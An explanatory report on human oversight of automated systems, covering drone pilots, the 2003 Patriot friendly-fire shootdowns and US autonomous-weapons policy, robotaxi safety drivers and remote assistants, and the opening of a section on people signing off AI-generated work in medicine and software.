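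Backup links can make a lost connection more dangerous near a hostile border, because the aircraft may keep flying towards the border at 350 knots while it switches from one link to another. Pilots may therefore turn the backups off, so that if the main link fails, the aircraft immediately follows its emergency plan and turns away.

Pilots also overrule the automation when they have information it lacks. The aircraft lands itself, and if it detects a problem with its approach, it climbs away to try again. That is usually sensible, but in icy cloud a second attempt may be more dangerous than an imperfect landing. The pilot can disable the automatic climb beforehand and still command one manually.

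Engineers could automate more of these decisions, but Cantwell objects that each new sensor or data connection costs millions of dollars to build and certify as safe for flight. "Keeping a human in the loop is often less expensive," Cantwell writes, so the operator stays to handle the remaining tasks. This reasoning fits the Global Hawk better than an elevator, because one pilot's wages are small compared with the cost of a large reconnaissance aircraft, and the cost of new software is spread over few aircraft.

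Much of the work of Predator and Reaper crews is finding and following people on the ground. Cullen's doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology describes how Reaper crews pass information among people in several places to find and kill targets. Somebody has to watch the video, talk to troops, check where friendly forces are and decide whether to fire, because an autopilot does none of these things.

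Even the decision to release a weapon can be made by someone other than the pilot. In 2015 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, demonstrated a tablet that let a soldier on the ground choose a weapon on an aircraft overhead and decide when to release it. The Marine Corps and the Army's special operations aviators set out to adopt the idea, but the Air Force did not. An experienced Air Force drone pilot told Matwick that pilots should keep the authority to release weapons.

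Manning and colleagues noted that operators watching a drone can have little to do for long periods, then sudden heavy work when something fails. Bainbridge had described the same pattern in chemical plants two decades earlier. Drone operators also cannot feel the aircraft shake or hear its engine change, so they depend on someone having put the right warning on the screen.

### Drones that fly with fighters

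The older arrangement was still growing in 2026. Unmanned Systems Technology, the trade publication that Rees co-founded, reported in November that General Atomics had opened a site in North Dakota to fly Reapers on missions for U.S. Africa Command. The Arizona Army National Guard was due to receive new Gray Eagles in 2027.

General Atomics was also preparing to build the FQ-42 in larger numbers, and in October 2026 it took on a partner to make the fuselages. The FQ-42 is one of the Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft, drones designed to fly alongside crewed fighters. A fighter pilot can hardly steer a second aircraft with a stick and pedals while flying the first, so if that pilot is to direct the drone, software has to do nearly all of its flying. The pilot gives the drone tasks, and under American policy on autonomous weapons, people still exercise judgement over the use of force.

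A fighter pilot supervising a drone would have much less attention to spare for it than a Reaper crew. Two people in a control station can spend a whole shift on one aircraft, checking its fuel and rewriting its emergency plan. The fighter pilot would also have to fly, and would be busiest in combat, when the drone was most likely to need help.

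## The Patriot missile system and the rule of human judgement

Patriot, the US Army's main air defence system, can select a target and fire at it without human approval. Its crew can stop it, but may have a minute or less to realise that something is wrong. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people.

### How Patriot selects a target

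A typical Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and several launchers, according to *Patriot*, a profile by CSIS, a Washington research institute. The radar tracks objects in the sky, and a computer classifies them by flight path and other characteristics. The categories include aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radar signals and so threaten the battery itself. The battery also sends a radio query called identification friend or foe (IFF). Equipment on a friendly aircraft should reply automatically, and the computer treats the lack of a reply as one sign of a hostile missile.

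What happens next depends on the firing mode:

| | Semi-automatic mode | Automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Who starts the engagement | The operator must authorise it, or nothing fires | The system fires unless the operator halts it |
| Operator's position | In the loop | On the loop |
| After launch | The operator can abort the missile in flight | The same |
| Main use | Aircraft | Ballistic missiles |

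John Hawley, an Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he explains that engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an American system of the 1970s for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. In a nuclear war, commanders would have accepted a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, where more objects can be mistaken for one another. When the Army first fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

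In the Gulf War of 1991, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode to defend against Iraq's Scud ballistic missiles, because shooting one down involves too many steps in too little time for a person to authorise each. Patriots reportedly had near misses with friendly aircraft but hit none, and the Army ended the war confident in the automatic mode. Hawley wrote a paper in 1992 warning about it but could not persuade the people who developed the system and its training.

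Hawley objected mainly that the automatic mode was nearly all or nothing. Once it was on, the crew had few ways to influence how the computer chose its targets. *The Human Side of Automation* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), an expanded version of the 1992 paper, distinguishes between sharing control with a computer and trading it away. It classifies a Patriot operator's switch to automatic as trading.

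### The British Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Royal Air Force (RAF) Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. It had just begun its descent when a Patriot missile hit it, killing the pilot and navigator. The fullest public account is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), which summarises the RAF's inquiry.

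The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on their display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. Their rules allowed them to fire in self-defence, and they did. Several safeguards should have prevented this:

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Encrypted IFF | The Tornado's equipment had a fault, probably in its power supply, that the cockpit did not display |
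| Unencrypted IFF | The battery had not loaded the codes |
| Classification software | Its criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just Iraq's, and the descending Tornado met them |
| Contact with headquarters | The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through another battery |
| Flight procedures | The approach route did not take account of where the Patriot batteries were |
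| The crew's judgement | Their training had taught them to fire early and trust the system, not to recognise false alarms |

The British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. If they had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a study of how the Army had fitted the system to its users, mentions in passing that the crew had less than ten seconds for the same engagement. That figure may cover just the last part of the sequence, so the British figure is probably the better guide to how long the crew had altogether.

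Even a full minute did not help the operators much, because they had already made the only check available on the spot and its result was wrong. Waiting could have killed them if the missile had been real.

According to the British summary, the crew, not the computer, launched the missile. If so, requiring a person to approve every shot would not have saved the Tornado, because people approved this one.

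### The Navy F/A-18

After a Patriot battery shot down the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before any missile was fired. According to Hawley, they left the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby. The computer could then select a target but not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, two F/A-18s were flying back to their aircraft carrier from near Karbala in central Iraq. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) summarises the findings of US Central Command, which ran the war. One Patriot battery reported an incoming missile, and the command centre labelled it a missile. Seconds later, another battery closer to the fighting also reported it and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery itself. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same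 hostile missile". Two Patriot missiles were fired, and Lieutenant Nathan White, the pilot of one of the jets, died.

Hawley describes the order that caused the launch. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, told the batteries, "Bring your launchers to ready," meaning only that they should prepare. But the batteries were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The director either did not know which mode they were in or had forgotten.

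The Washington Post reported that the command centre ordered the launch. But *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, an NBC News story, quotes a finding that the centre "ordered the targeted battery to launch status", which fits Hawley's account better. If Hawley is right, the post-Tornado safeguard failed because an order that sounded like preparation was in effect an order to fire.

The accounts also differ about what the radar had detected. Central Command and, in 2007, Hawley said that the operators mistook the jet for a missile. Ten years later, Hawley wrote that radar interference had created a false track where there was no missile. The interceptor's own seeker, used for the final approach, then locked onto the F/A-18. If so, nobody could have recognised the jet by studying the track more carefully, because the track did not come from the jet.

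### What the inquiries blamed

The British inquiry spread the responsibility. Ivor Caplin, a defence minister, told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame". In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the tactical director for failing to abort the missiles after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unjustified and attributed it to hindsight. Central Command said in December 2004 that no disciplinary action was warranted. White's father, a former combat pilot, said he did not hold the crews responsible.

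The recommended reprimand is close to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, since it singled out the person nearest the failure. The outcome fits her idea less well, because Central Command planned no punishment and most official criticism was of equipment, training and procedures.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It judged the missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and none of them did any damage. But the coalition flew some 41,000 sorties in the same month, so the sky contained thousands of friendly flights for every enemy missile. A rough calculation shows why this mattered:

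2 shootdowns ÷ 41,000 sorties ≈ 1 in 20,000

2 shootdowns ÷ 11 engagements ≈ 18%

Patriot shot at one friendly flight in 20,000, but real missiles were so rare that nearly one in five of its engagements was against a friendly aircraft. A crew who knew only the first figure would have had good reason to trust the computer, but they needed the second to judge whether to follow an instruction to fire.

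The panel found that encrypted IFF had performed "very poorly", as it had in many training exercises, and was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. It also thought Patriot's "largely automatic" operation suited heavy missile attacks better than the war in Iraq. It recommended giving operators more control.

### Crews who became supervisors

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air defence centre at Fort Bliss, Texas, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and Hawley's laboratory investigated the question.

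Hawley traced the shootdowns to decisions made years earlier. The designers had automated what they could and left the rest to operators, giving little thought to what the rest was or whether people could do it. Tests had shown that the software sometimes misclassified targets, but the Army neither fully corrected the problem nor taught crews about it. Patriot's culture was instead one of "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question."

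The Army made this worse after 1991 by training crews less and putting less experienced soldiers in the control stations. Soldiers practised drills until they could carry out each step, but the drills did not teach them to question whether a track made sense. The Army's own board called Patriot "too lethal" for crews "trained to such a limited standard". According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track other aircraft "have atrophied". Bainbridge had warned 20 years earlier that supervisors would lose skills in this way.

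Patriot, like other systems of its kind, already had to operate under "positive human control", but according to Hawley nobody had clearly defined the term. Developers and commanders said they met the requirement even if they had little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". Hawley concluded that an automated weapon with a badly trained crew is in practice fully automated.

Hawley and the Defense Science Board both found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Hawley had predicted trouble in 1992 and so had a reason to see the shootdowns as confirmation, but the board had no such reason.

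Hawley did not want to abolish the automatic mode. If dozens of missiles arrive at once, operators who check each one could be overwhelmed. Crews therefore have to learn when to leave the system alone as well as when to doubt it.

### What the Army changed

The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, made the quickest change. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without specific permission, even in self-defence. Getting permission often takes longer than a ballistic missile's flight allows, so the rule effectively put Patriot out of action. Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot was protecting, so nobody found out what harm the delay would have done. The Air Force still held this authority in 2017.

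The Army added oversight to its firing decisions and taught trainees to question how the system had classified a target. It also tried moving the decision to fire from two people in a van to a larger command post with a better picture of the airspace.

Hawley reports that mistaken engagements of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" in a 2006 test of new software and the new command post. The test unit had been poorly trained, so the results do not show how well an expert crew would have done. But Army evaluators concluded that the new software required more of operators than the normal training standard provided, a conclusion mostly ignored in the request to release the software.

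In 2017 Hawley thought the Army had accepted the most important lesson, that the system is not always right. But training was not much longer than before, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became truly proficient. When tests departed from the script, soldiers made the same kinds of mistakes again.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's general policy on such weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers to let commanders and operators apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original, *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), used the same phrase.

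Several of the directive's more specific requirements address problems that Patriot had in 2003:

- **Testing.** The military must test the weapon under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts.
- **Limits.** The weapon must finish an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator.
- **Displays.** Trained operators must be able to tell what the weapon is doing and which actions are left to them, and to switch its functions on and off.
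- **Training.** The military must establish training and tactics for each system.
- **Senior review.** Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and again before the military fields them.

A display that clearly showed "ready" to mean "fire" might have saved the F/A-18.

The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve every shot. A commander could exercise judgement earlier, for example by deciding where and when to turn on an automatic mode. An older American law on strategic missile defence was stricter, and forbade systems that could open fire without an "affirmative human decision".

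The directive also exempts some weapons from the senior review, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or mass attacks. Patriot's automatic mode appears to qualify. The exemption is understandable, because such attacks leave little time to ask anyone. But it lets some of the weapons whose supervisors have the least time to intervene skip the highest level of review, though the rules on testing, displays and training still apply.

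Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for limits on autonomous weapons, complained that the revision missed an opportunity to clear up ambiguities in the original. The vagueness is useful because a level of judgement that suits a planned drone strike would make missile defence impossible. But without a definition, it is hard to show that any particular crew exercised too little judgement.

### The rule in 2026

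The directive was still the governing policy in mid-2026. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and specify what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and the weapon would have to record how it selected its targets. The Pentagon would have to keep a central record of failures and near misses.

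The same bill urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI. It would give more work to the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide to launch a nuclear weapon, which is stricter than any of its provisions on conventional weapons.

Meanwhile, President Trump told the military in June to adopt AI faster (Weaver, 2026, *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*). In October, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, and an internal memo two months later set deadlines for planning it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Critics at a Washington hearing in September warned that AI could propose targets faster than people can check them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI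 military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If they are right, Patriot's problem could spread from missile defence, where the enemy sets the pace, to attacks that commanders could choose to plan more slowly.

### Responsibility or someone to blame

Many people think a human should be accountable for a decision to kill, which the Senate draft calls "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". A sceptic could reply that a person with a few seconds and a misleading display does not improve the decision and only provides someone to punish if it is wrong.

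The Patriot shootdowns do not fully support the sceptic, because the people involved could have changed the outcome. A short delay would probably have saved the Tornado, and the launchers on standby on 2 April fired only after the tactical director gave an order. The Army needed someone to judge ambiguous targets, a leftover task that the computer did badly, and there is no sign that it kept crews in order to blame them.

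But the ability to stop a weapon is not enough to make someone responsible for what it does. The Tornado's attackers could have held their fire, but their information gave them reason to shoot. The tactical director had authority over the launchers but did not understand what the order would do. Most of the moral responsibility belongs to the people who chose the classification criteria, shortened the training, left the IFF problem unsolved and decided to use the automatic mode in a sky full of friendly aircraft. They had much more time and knowledge than the operators did.

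An operator at the console in the last minute is therefore useful mainly when that person has practised overruling the computer and has information it lacks, such as where friendly aircraft are flying. Crews' successful interventions are as hard to count as the accidents that airline pilots prevent. The record of near misses in the Senate's draft could supply some evidence if it includes shots that operators stopped.

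## Robotaxis: safety drivers, monitors and remote staff

Robotaxi companies put safety drivers in test vehicles because the software was unfinished, but they always meant to remove the drivers eventually. Since then the supervisor has tended to move in stages, first to the passenger seat and then to an office that may be in another country, with less control over the car after each move.

| Role | Place | What the person can do |
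|---|---|---|
| Safety driver | Driver's seat | Steer, brake or accelerate at any moment |
| Monitor | Passenger seat | Stop the car or call for help |
| Remote assistant | Office | Answer the car's questions and suggest a path |
| Remote driver | Office | Steer and accelerate, usually at very low speed |
| Field staff | Sent to the car | Drive a stuck car away by hand |

A safety driver is on the loop, whereas most remote assistants do not watch a car at all until it asks for help.

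### The crash in Tempe

Of these people, only the safety driver has the controls needed to avoid a crash at full speed. On the night of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car had been driving itself for 19 minutes, with an operator, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. The fullest account is the federal accident investigators' report, NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

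| Seconds before impact | How the software classified Herzberg | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | A vehicle, not in the car's path | None |
| 5.2 | An unknown, stationary object | None |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | A vehicle or an unknown object, changing several times | None |
| 2.6 | A bicycle, first stationary, then moving along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | An unknown object partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
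| 1.2 | A bicycle in the car's path | Suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The same | Sounded an alarm and planned to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | The same | Vasquez took the wheel |

Each time the software reclassified the woman walking across the road, it discarded its record of where she had been and treated her as a new object. The designers had not allowed for people crossing outside a crosswalk, and the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

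Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard or swerving for hazards that did not exist. During that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator was supposed to take over, but the system did not alert the operator that the delay had begun. Afterwards, the car would brake hard only if it could avoid the crash completely within its braking limit. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, without braking hard to soften the impact.

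The Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize one system's commands over the other's. Volvo later simulated how its braking system would have responded to 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. The car avoided her in 17 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three.

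That left Vasquez to do any emergency braking. While the car was moving, she spent about a third of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down again six seconds before the impact and up about one second before it.

She probably could have stopped in time if she had been watching. The car was about 350 feet away when its sensors first detected Herzberg, and investigators found that nothing blocked the view. Allowing a second and a half to react, and using the police estimate of how hard the car could brake:

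65 feet a second × 1.5 seconds + 70 feet of braking ≈ 170 feet

But Uber had made inattention more likely. Until autumn 2017 it put two people in each test car, then combined their jobs so that it could run more cars. The second person mostly watched a laptop and might not have seen Herzberg any sooner, but would have made it harder for the operator to stream a show unnoticed. Managers seldom checked the videos from inside the cars, though they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018. Operators could also work for four and a half hours before a compulsory break, far longer than people can stay vigilant, according to the research Bainbridge cited.

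The NTSB determined that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car. The contributing causes it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against automation complacency, Arizona's insufficient oversight, and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by a company that had not made safety its top priority, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019).

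Only Vasquez, the safety driver, faced criminal charges. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment, a lesser offence, in July 2023, and the judge sentenced her to three years' supervised probation. Uber had settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash for an undisclosed sum.

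The prosecutions fit the idea of the moral crumple zone better than the investigation does, because only the operator was charged. But Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear view, which is more control than the idea assumes. There is also no evidence that Uber put her in the car to take the blame. Uber needed someone to brake in an emergency because its own design left that task to the operator.

### A request for help, step by step

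Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, Alphabet, opened rides with no employee in the car to the public near Phoenix in 2020. Its cars still consult people. In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how they used remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks and had bought Uber's self-driving division, replied that its staff could advise a truck but not drive it. Waymo's reply gave a similar account in more detail, with an example of a car that needed to get around an obstacle:

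1. The car meets an ambiguous situation and sends a request. It stays in control and keeps working on the problem.
2. Software assigns the request to an agent who has passed a test for that type of request. Data typically takes 150 milliseconds to travel one way between the car and an American centre, or 250 milliseconds for a centre in the Philippines.
3. The agent looks at the scene and suggests a path. On average, the car has an answer within seconds of asking.
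4. The car checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect. In Waymo's example, a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path, so the car waited.
5. When the road was clear, the car backed up to make space. The agent proposed that it rejoin the road, and it did.
6. The agent returns to a pool and takes the next request, from any car.

In the vast majority of cases, a car that requests help from a remote agent resolves the situation before the agent answers. If the car loses its connection, it is designed to find a safe place to pull over.

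An answer that takes seconds is too slow to prevent a collision, and Waymo does not ask its agents to prevent one. They don't have to watch the road in case something goes wrong, so they avoid the vigilance problem that Vasquez faced. But they can help only if the car detects that it needs help.

Companies differ in how far they let remote staff go beyond advising a car to driving it. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, but as of February 2026 nobody had used it outside training. Tesla gives its remote operators more control. According to its letter of March 2026, they can drive a stopped car themselves at up to 10 mph as a last resort, which may save waiting for someone to come and move it.

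### Staff per car

Companies and reporters count these workers in different ways, so the published figures are hard to compare:

| Company and date | Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | 1.5 workers per car | Operations staff of all kinds |
| Cruise, November 2023 | 1 person per 15 to 20 cars | Remote assistants only |
| Cruise, November 2023 | A request every 4 to 5 miles | Includes requests that the car then resolved itself |
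| Baidu, mid-2024 | Reportedly 1 person per 3 cars | Remote operators who could also drive the car |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 70 people for 3,000 cars | Remote assistants on duty worldwide; the whole fleet, including parked cars |
| Tesla, March 2026 | No number given | Remote operators at two American centres |

Soon after a car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet in San Francisco, The New York Times reported that the company had 1.5 workers for each car. Cruise responded with two other figures, including its ratio of remote assistants to cars. That ratio is a better measure of how much help the cars needed with driving, because the 1.5 workers apparently included people who did jobs that any fleet needs. An ordinary taxi that runs around the clock also needs several drivers, so the 1.5 figure is weak evidence for critics' claim that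 the cars were barely autonomous.

Waymo told Markey that its ratio of operators to vehicles was confidential, but it disclosed enough to work out a rough one. Waymo (2026) also published its staff and fleet figures, which come to roughly 43 cars per agent. It also reported more than four million miles of driving a week:

70 agents × 168 hours = 11,760 agent-hours a week

4,000,000 miles ÷ 11,760 agent-hours ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

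If Waymo's cars sent help requests as often as Cruise's did in 2023, each agent would receive about 70 to 85 an hour. An agent might just be able to handle that many if most requests took seconds or resolved themselves, so the small number of agents doesn't prove that requests are rare. Waymo wrote that requests per mile had fallen materially, but it withheld the rate as a trade secret.

The other companies were no more open about it. Senator Markey's office (2026) complained of a "stunning lack of transparency" and found that safety practices varied widely. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described "a small army of human overseers" behind the industry's vehicles. Waymo has few such overseers, and about half of them are in the Philippines.

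Companies want remote staff because a remote assistant, unlike a Docklands attendant or an elevator operator, can serve dozens of vehicles. The owner therefore saves most of the drivers' wages before the software can handle everything.

Shared remote staff can fall behind when many cars need help at once. In December 2025, a power failure put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but some first sent a confirmation request to the few dozen remote staff. The company said that the spike in requests caused a backlog, and stationary cars added to the congestion.

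### Tesla's monitors

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, predicted in 2019 that the company would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. In January 2025 he promised a paid service in Austin, Texas, that June, with nobody in the cars. The service opened on 22 June with an employee in the passenger seat of every car.

The monitor could stop the car but had no pedals. Moving the employee out of the driver's seat made the car look driverless, but Tesla still had to pay the employee, and the move probably made it harder to intervene. When Tesla began carrying passengers around San Francisco that summer, its employees sat in the driver's seat because the company had no California permit to operate without a driver. Texas did not require such a permit at the time, so the law explains the difference between the two cities better than the software does.

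In October 2025 Musk said that the monitors would be gone from large parts of Austin by the end of the year, and in January 2026 he announced that Tesla had begun rides without them. Most of the fleet kept its monitors much longer. Seven months after the announcement, Bonk (2026) reported in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* that the Austin fleet appeared to be running without monitors. The evidence came from a website that tracks the cars, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026). Tesla had told Markey in March 2026 that it had run a "fully autonomous rideshare service" in Austin since June 2025, a period that included months with a monitor in every car.

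Tesla's mileage without monitors then grew quickly. In July 2026 its head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). By early September the total had reportedly reached one million (Dow, 2026, *Tesla announces Robotaxi has driven 1 million unsupervised miles*).

These totals show that Tesla can run a service without staff in the car, but not how safe the service is. An insurance industry study published that July compared Waymo with human drivers, whose rate it put at 4.06 crashes per million miles. At that rate, people would have had one or two crashes in 380,000 miles, so a clean record over that distance could easily be luck. There may also have been minor crashes that were not counted as "notable".

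Motorhead, a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five interventions by remote operators in federal crash reports and questioned whether the cars were really autonomous (*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, 2026). Five interventions do not settle that question, since Tesla openly gives its operators limited control, but they make it important to know whether each operator was rescuing a stuck car or helped to cause the crash.

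### Waymo's safety record and the freeway ban

Waymo has far more evidence. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, according to its safety data. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Waymo was providing more than half a million rides a week in November, and that its cars had been in 82% fewer crashes causing injury than comparable human drivers. Waymo (2026) says it compares its cars with people driving in the same areas over the same period, and counts crashes regardless of fault.

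The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, independently reached a similar conclusion. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that, over about 50 million miles, the institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, cautioned in Sataua's article that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so data from older miles may be of little use in judging today's cars. The crash rate also reflects the combined work of the cars and their remote staff, and nobody has measured how the cars would perform without that help.

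Waymo's comparison uses human crash rates for surface streets, not freeways. The company began offering rides on California freeways in November 2025. On 5 November 2026, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on U.S. Route 101 near Burlingame. Another, on a San Francisco freeway, tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were holding back traffic. There were no injuries or collisions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their repeated entry into work zones "an imminent hazard to public safety".

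Waymo then paused freeway rides in its other markets too. It had also paused them after similar incidents in May and gradually resumed from late July, but its changes did not solve the problem, according to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026). Waymo kept testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, bringing back safety drivers for the one part of the job that the cars could not yet do reliably.

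In both kinds of incident, people had temporarily changed how the road worked. Workers had closed lanes, and police officers were slowing traffic where cars could normally overtake. A human driver understands why a row of patrol cars is weaving slowly across every lane and stays behind it. Remote assistants would presumably have understood too, but a car does not request their help when its software misreads the scene with high confidence. A work zone may therefore produce no requests at all, unlike the San Francisco blackout, which produced too many.

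### Permits in California and liability in Britain

California controls robotaxis mainly through permits. The DMV issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and deployment. The state's Public Utilities Commission decides which companies may carry paying passengers.

| California DMV permit | Who must be there |
|---|---|
| Testing with a driver | A trained test driver in the driver's seat, ready to take over |
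| Driverless testing | Nobody in the car; a remote operator must have a communication link to it |
| Deployment | Nobody in the car, within the conditions that the DMV has approved |

A company gains broader permission to operate by satisfying the regulator, which can later reduce that permission. In November 2026 the DMV took only six days to bar Waymo from freeways. Arizona's oversight of Uber in 2018 was much weaker.

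California has had trouble applying ordinary traffic law to cars without drivers. In September 2025, police in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn but could not write a ticket because there was no driver to name on it. A 2024 state law lets police send the company a notice of noncompliance starting in July 2026. The notice is not a fine, but it also goes to the DMV, so the regulator has a record to act on.

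Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets out who is responsible for the driving. A company that wants its car to count as self-driving must become an "authorised self-driving entity", responsible for how the car drives. While the system is driving, the person in the driver's seat, called the "user-in-charge", is immune from prosecution for speeding, dangerous driving and other offences that arise from how the car drives. The user is still responsible for matters such as insurance and seat belts, and must take over if the car signals them to do so with enough warning.

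The regulator can fine the company, order it to make changes or withdraw its authorisation, but the company does not simply inherit the driver's criminal liability. Managers can face prosecution if the company hides safety information. If a car has no user-in-charge, as with a robotaxi, a separately licensed operator must oversee the journey. Under a 2018 law, an injured person claims from the car's insurer, which can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. The government plans to bring the whole system into force in the second half of 2027.

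The protection applies only when a car is driving itself, which requires that no individual is controlling it, or monitoring it or its surroundings "with a view to immediate intervention". A company therefore cannot claim that its car is self-driving while relying on someone to catch its mistakes, and that person gets no new protection. Uber's car in Tempe would have failed the test because Vasquez was supposed to be watching, so the Act would have left her liable as the driver.

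### Out of the car or out of sight

Residual tasks explain Waymo's use of safety drivers better than liability does. Waymo removed the drivers when the software was good enough and brought them back on freeways when it was not. If liability were the main reason for keeping a person in a robotaxi, companies should have waited for a law like Britain's before removing the driver, but Waymo did not. It already owned the cars and employed or hired the safety drivers, so, like an airline, it would have borne most of the cost of a crash either way.

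Moving liability to the company protects the occupant, who might otherwise take the blame for a machine's driving, but the machine still needs people to help it. Reimer objects to the word "autonomous" because of these "human components behind the scenes". Senator Markey's office argued in its report on the companies' replies that a car with nobody aboard needs much stricter safeguards for remote assistance than one with a safety driver. That seems right, since no one in the car can correct a bad answer from remote staff.

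It is less clear when remote workers would be blamed for a crash. By Waymo's account, the car decides whether to accept an agent's advice and remains in control throughout, which makes it hard to blame the agent. But the company suspends an agent's certification immediately after a mistake, and an agent who approves a bad path after looking at a screen for a few seconds could still be the easiest person to blame for what the car does next. Tesla's remote operators are more exposed, because someone who steers a car at 10 mph from another city is driving it. The British Act's protection for a user-in-charge would not help that operator, since it applies only to someone in the vehicle.

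## AI in medicine and software: the person who signs off

In radiology and software development, AI can now produce finished work, such as a report on a scan or a change to a program, which a person approves before anyone uses it. This person in the loop usually has far more time to decide than a Patriot crew or a robotaxi's safety driver. But checking the work properly can take nearly as long as doing it, and the person can approve it in a second without checking.

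### What a radiologist's signature does

Radiologists interpret X-rays and other scans and write reports that other doctors rely on. A radiologist who signs a report takes professional responsibility for it. If the report misses a tumour and the patient sues, the court will ask whether a competent radiologist would have seen it.

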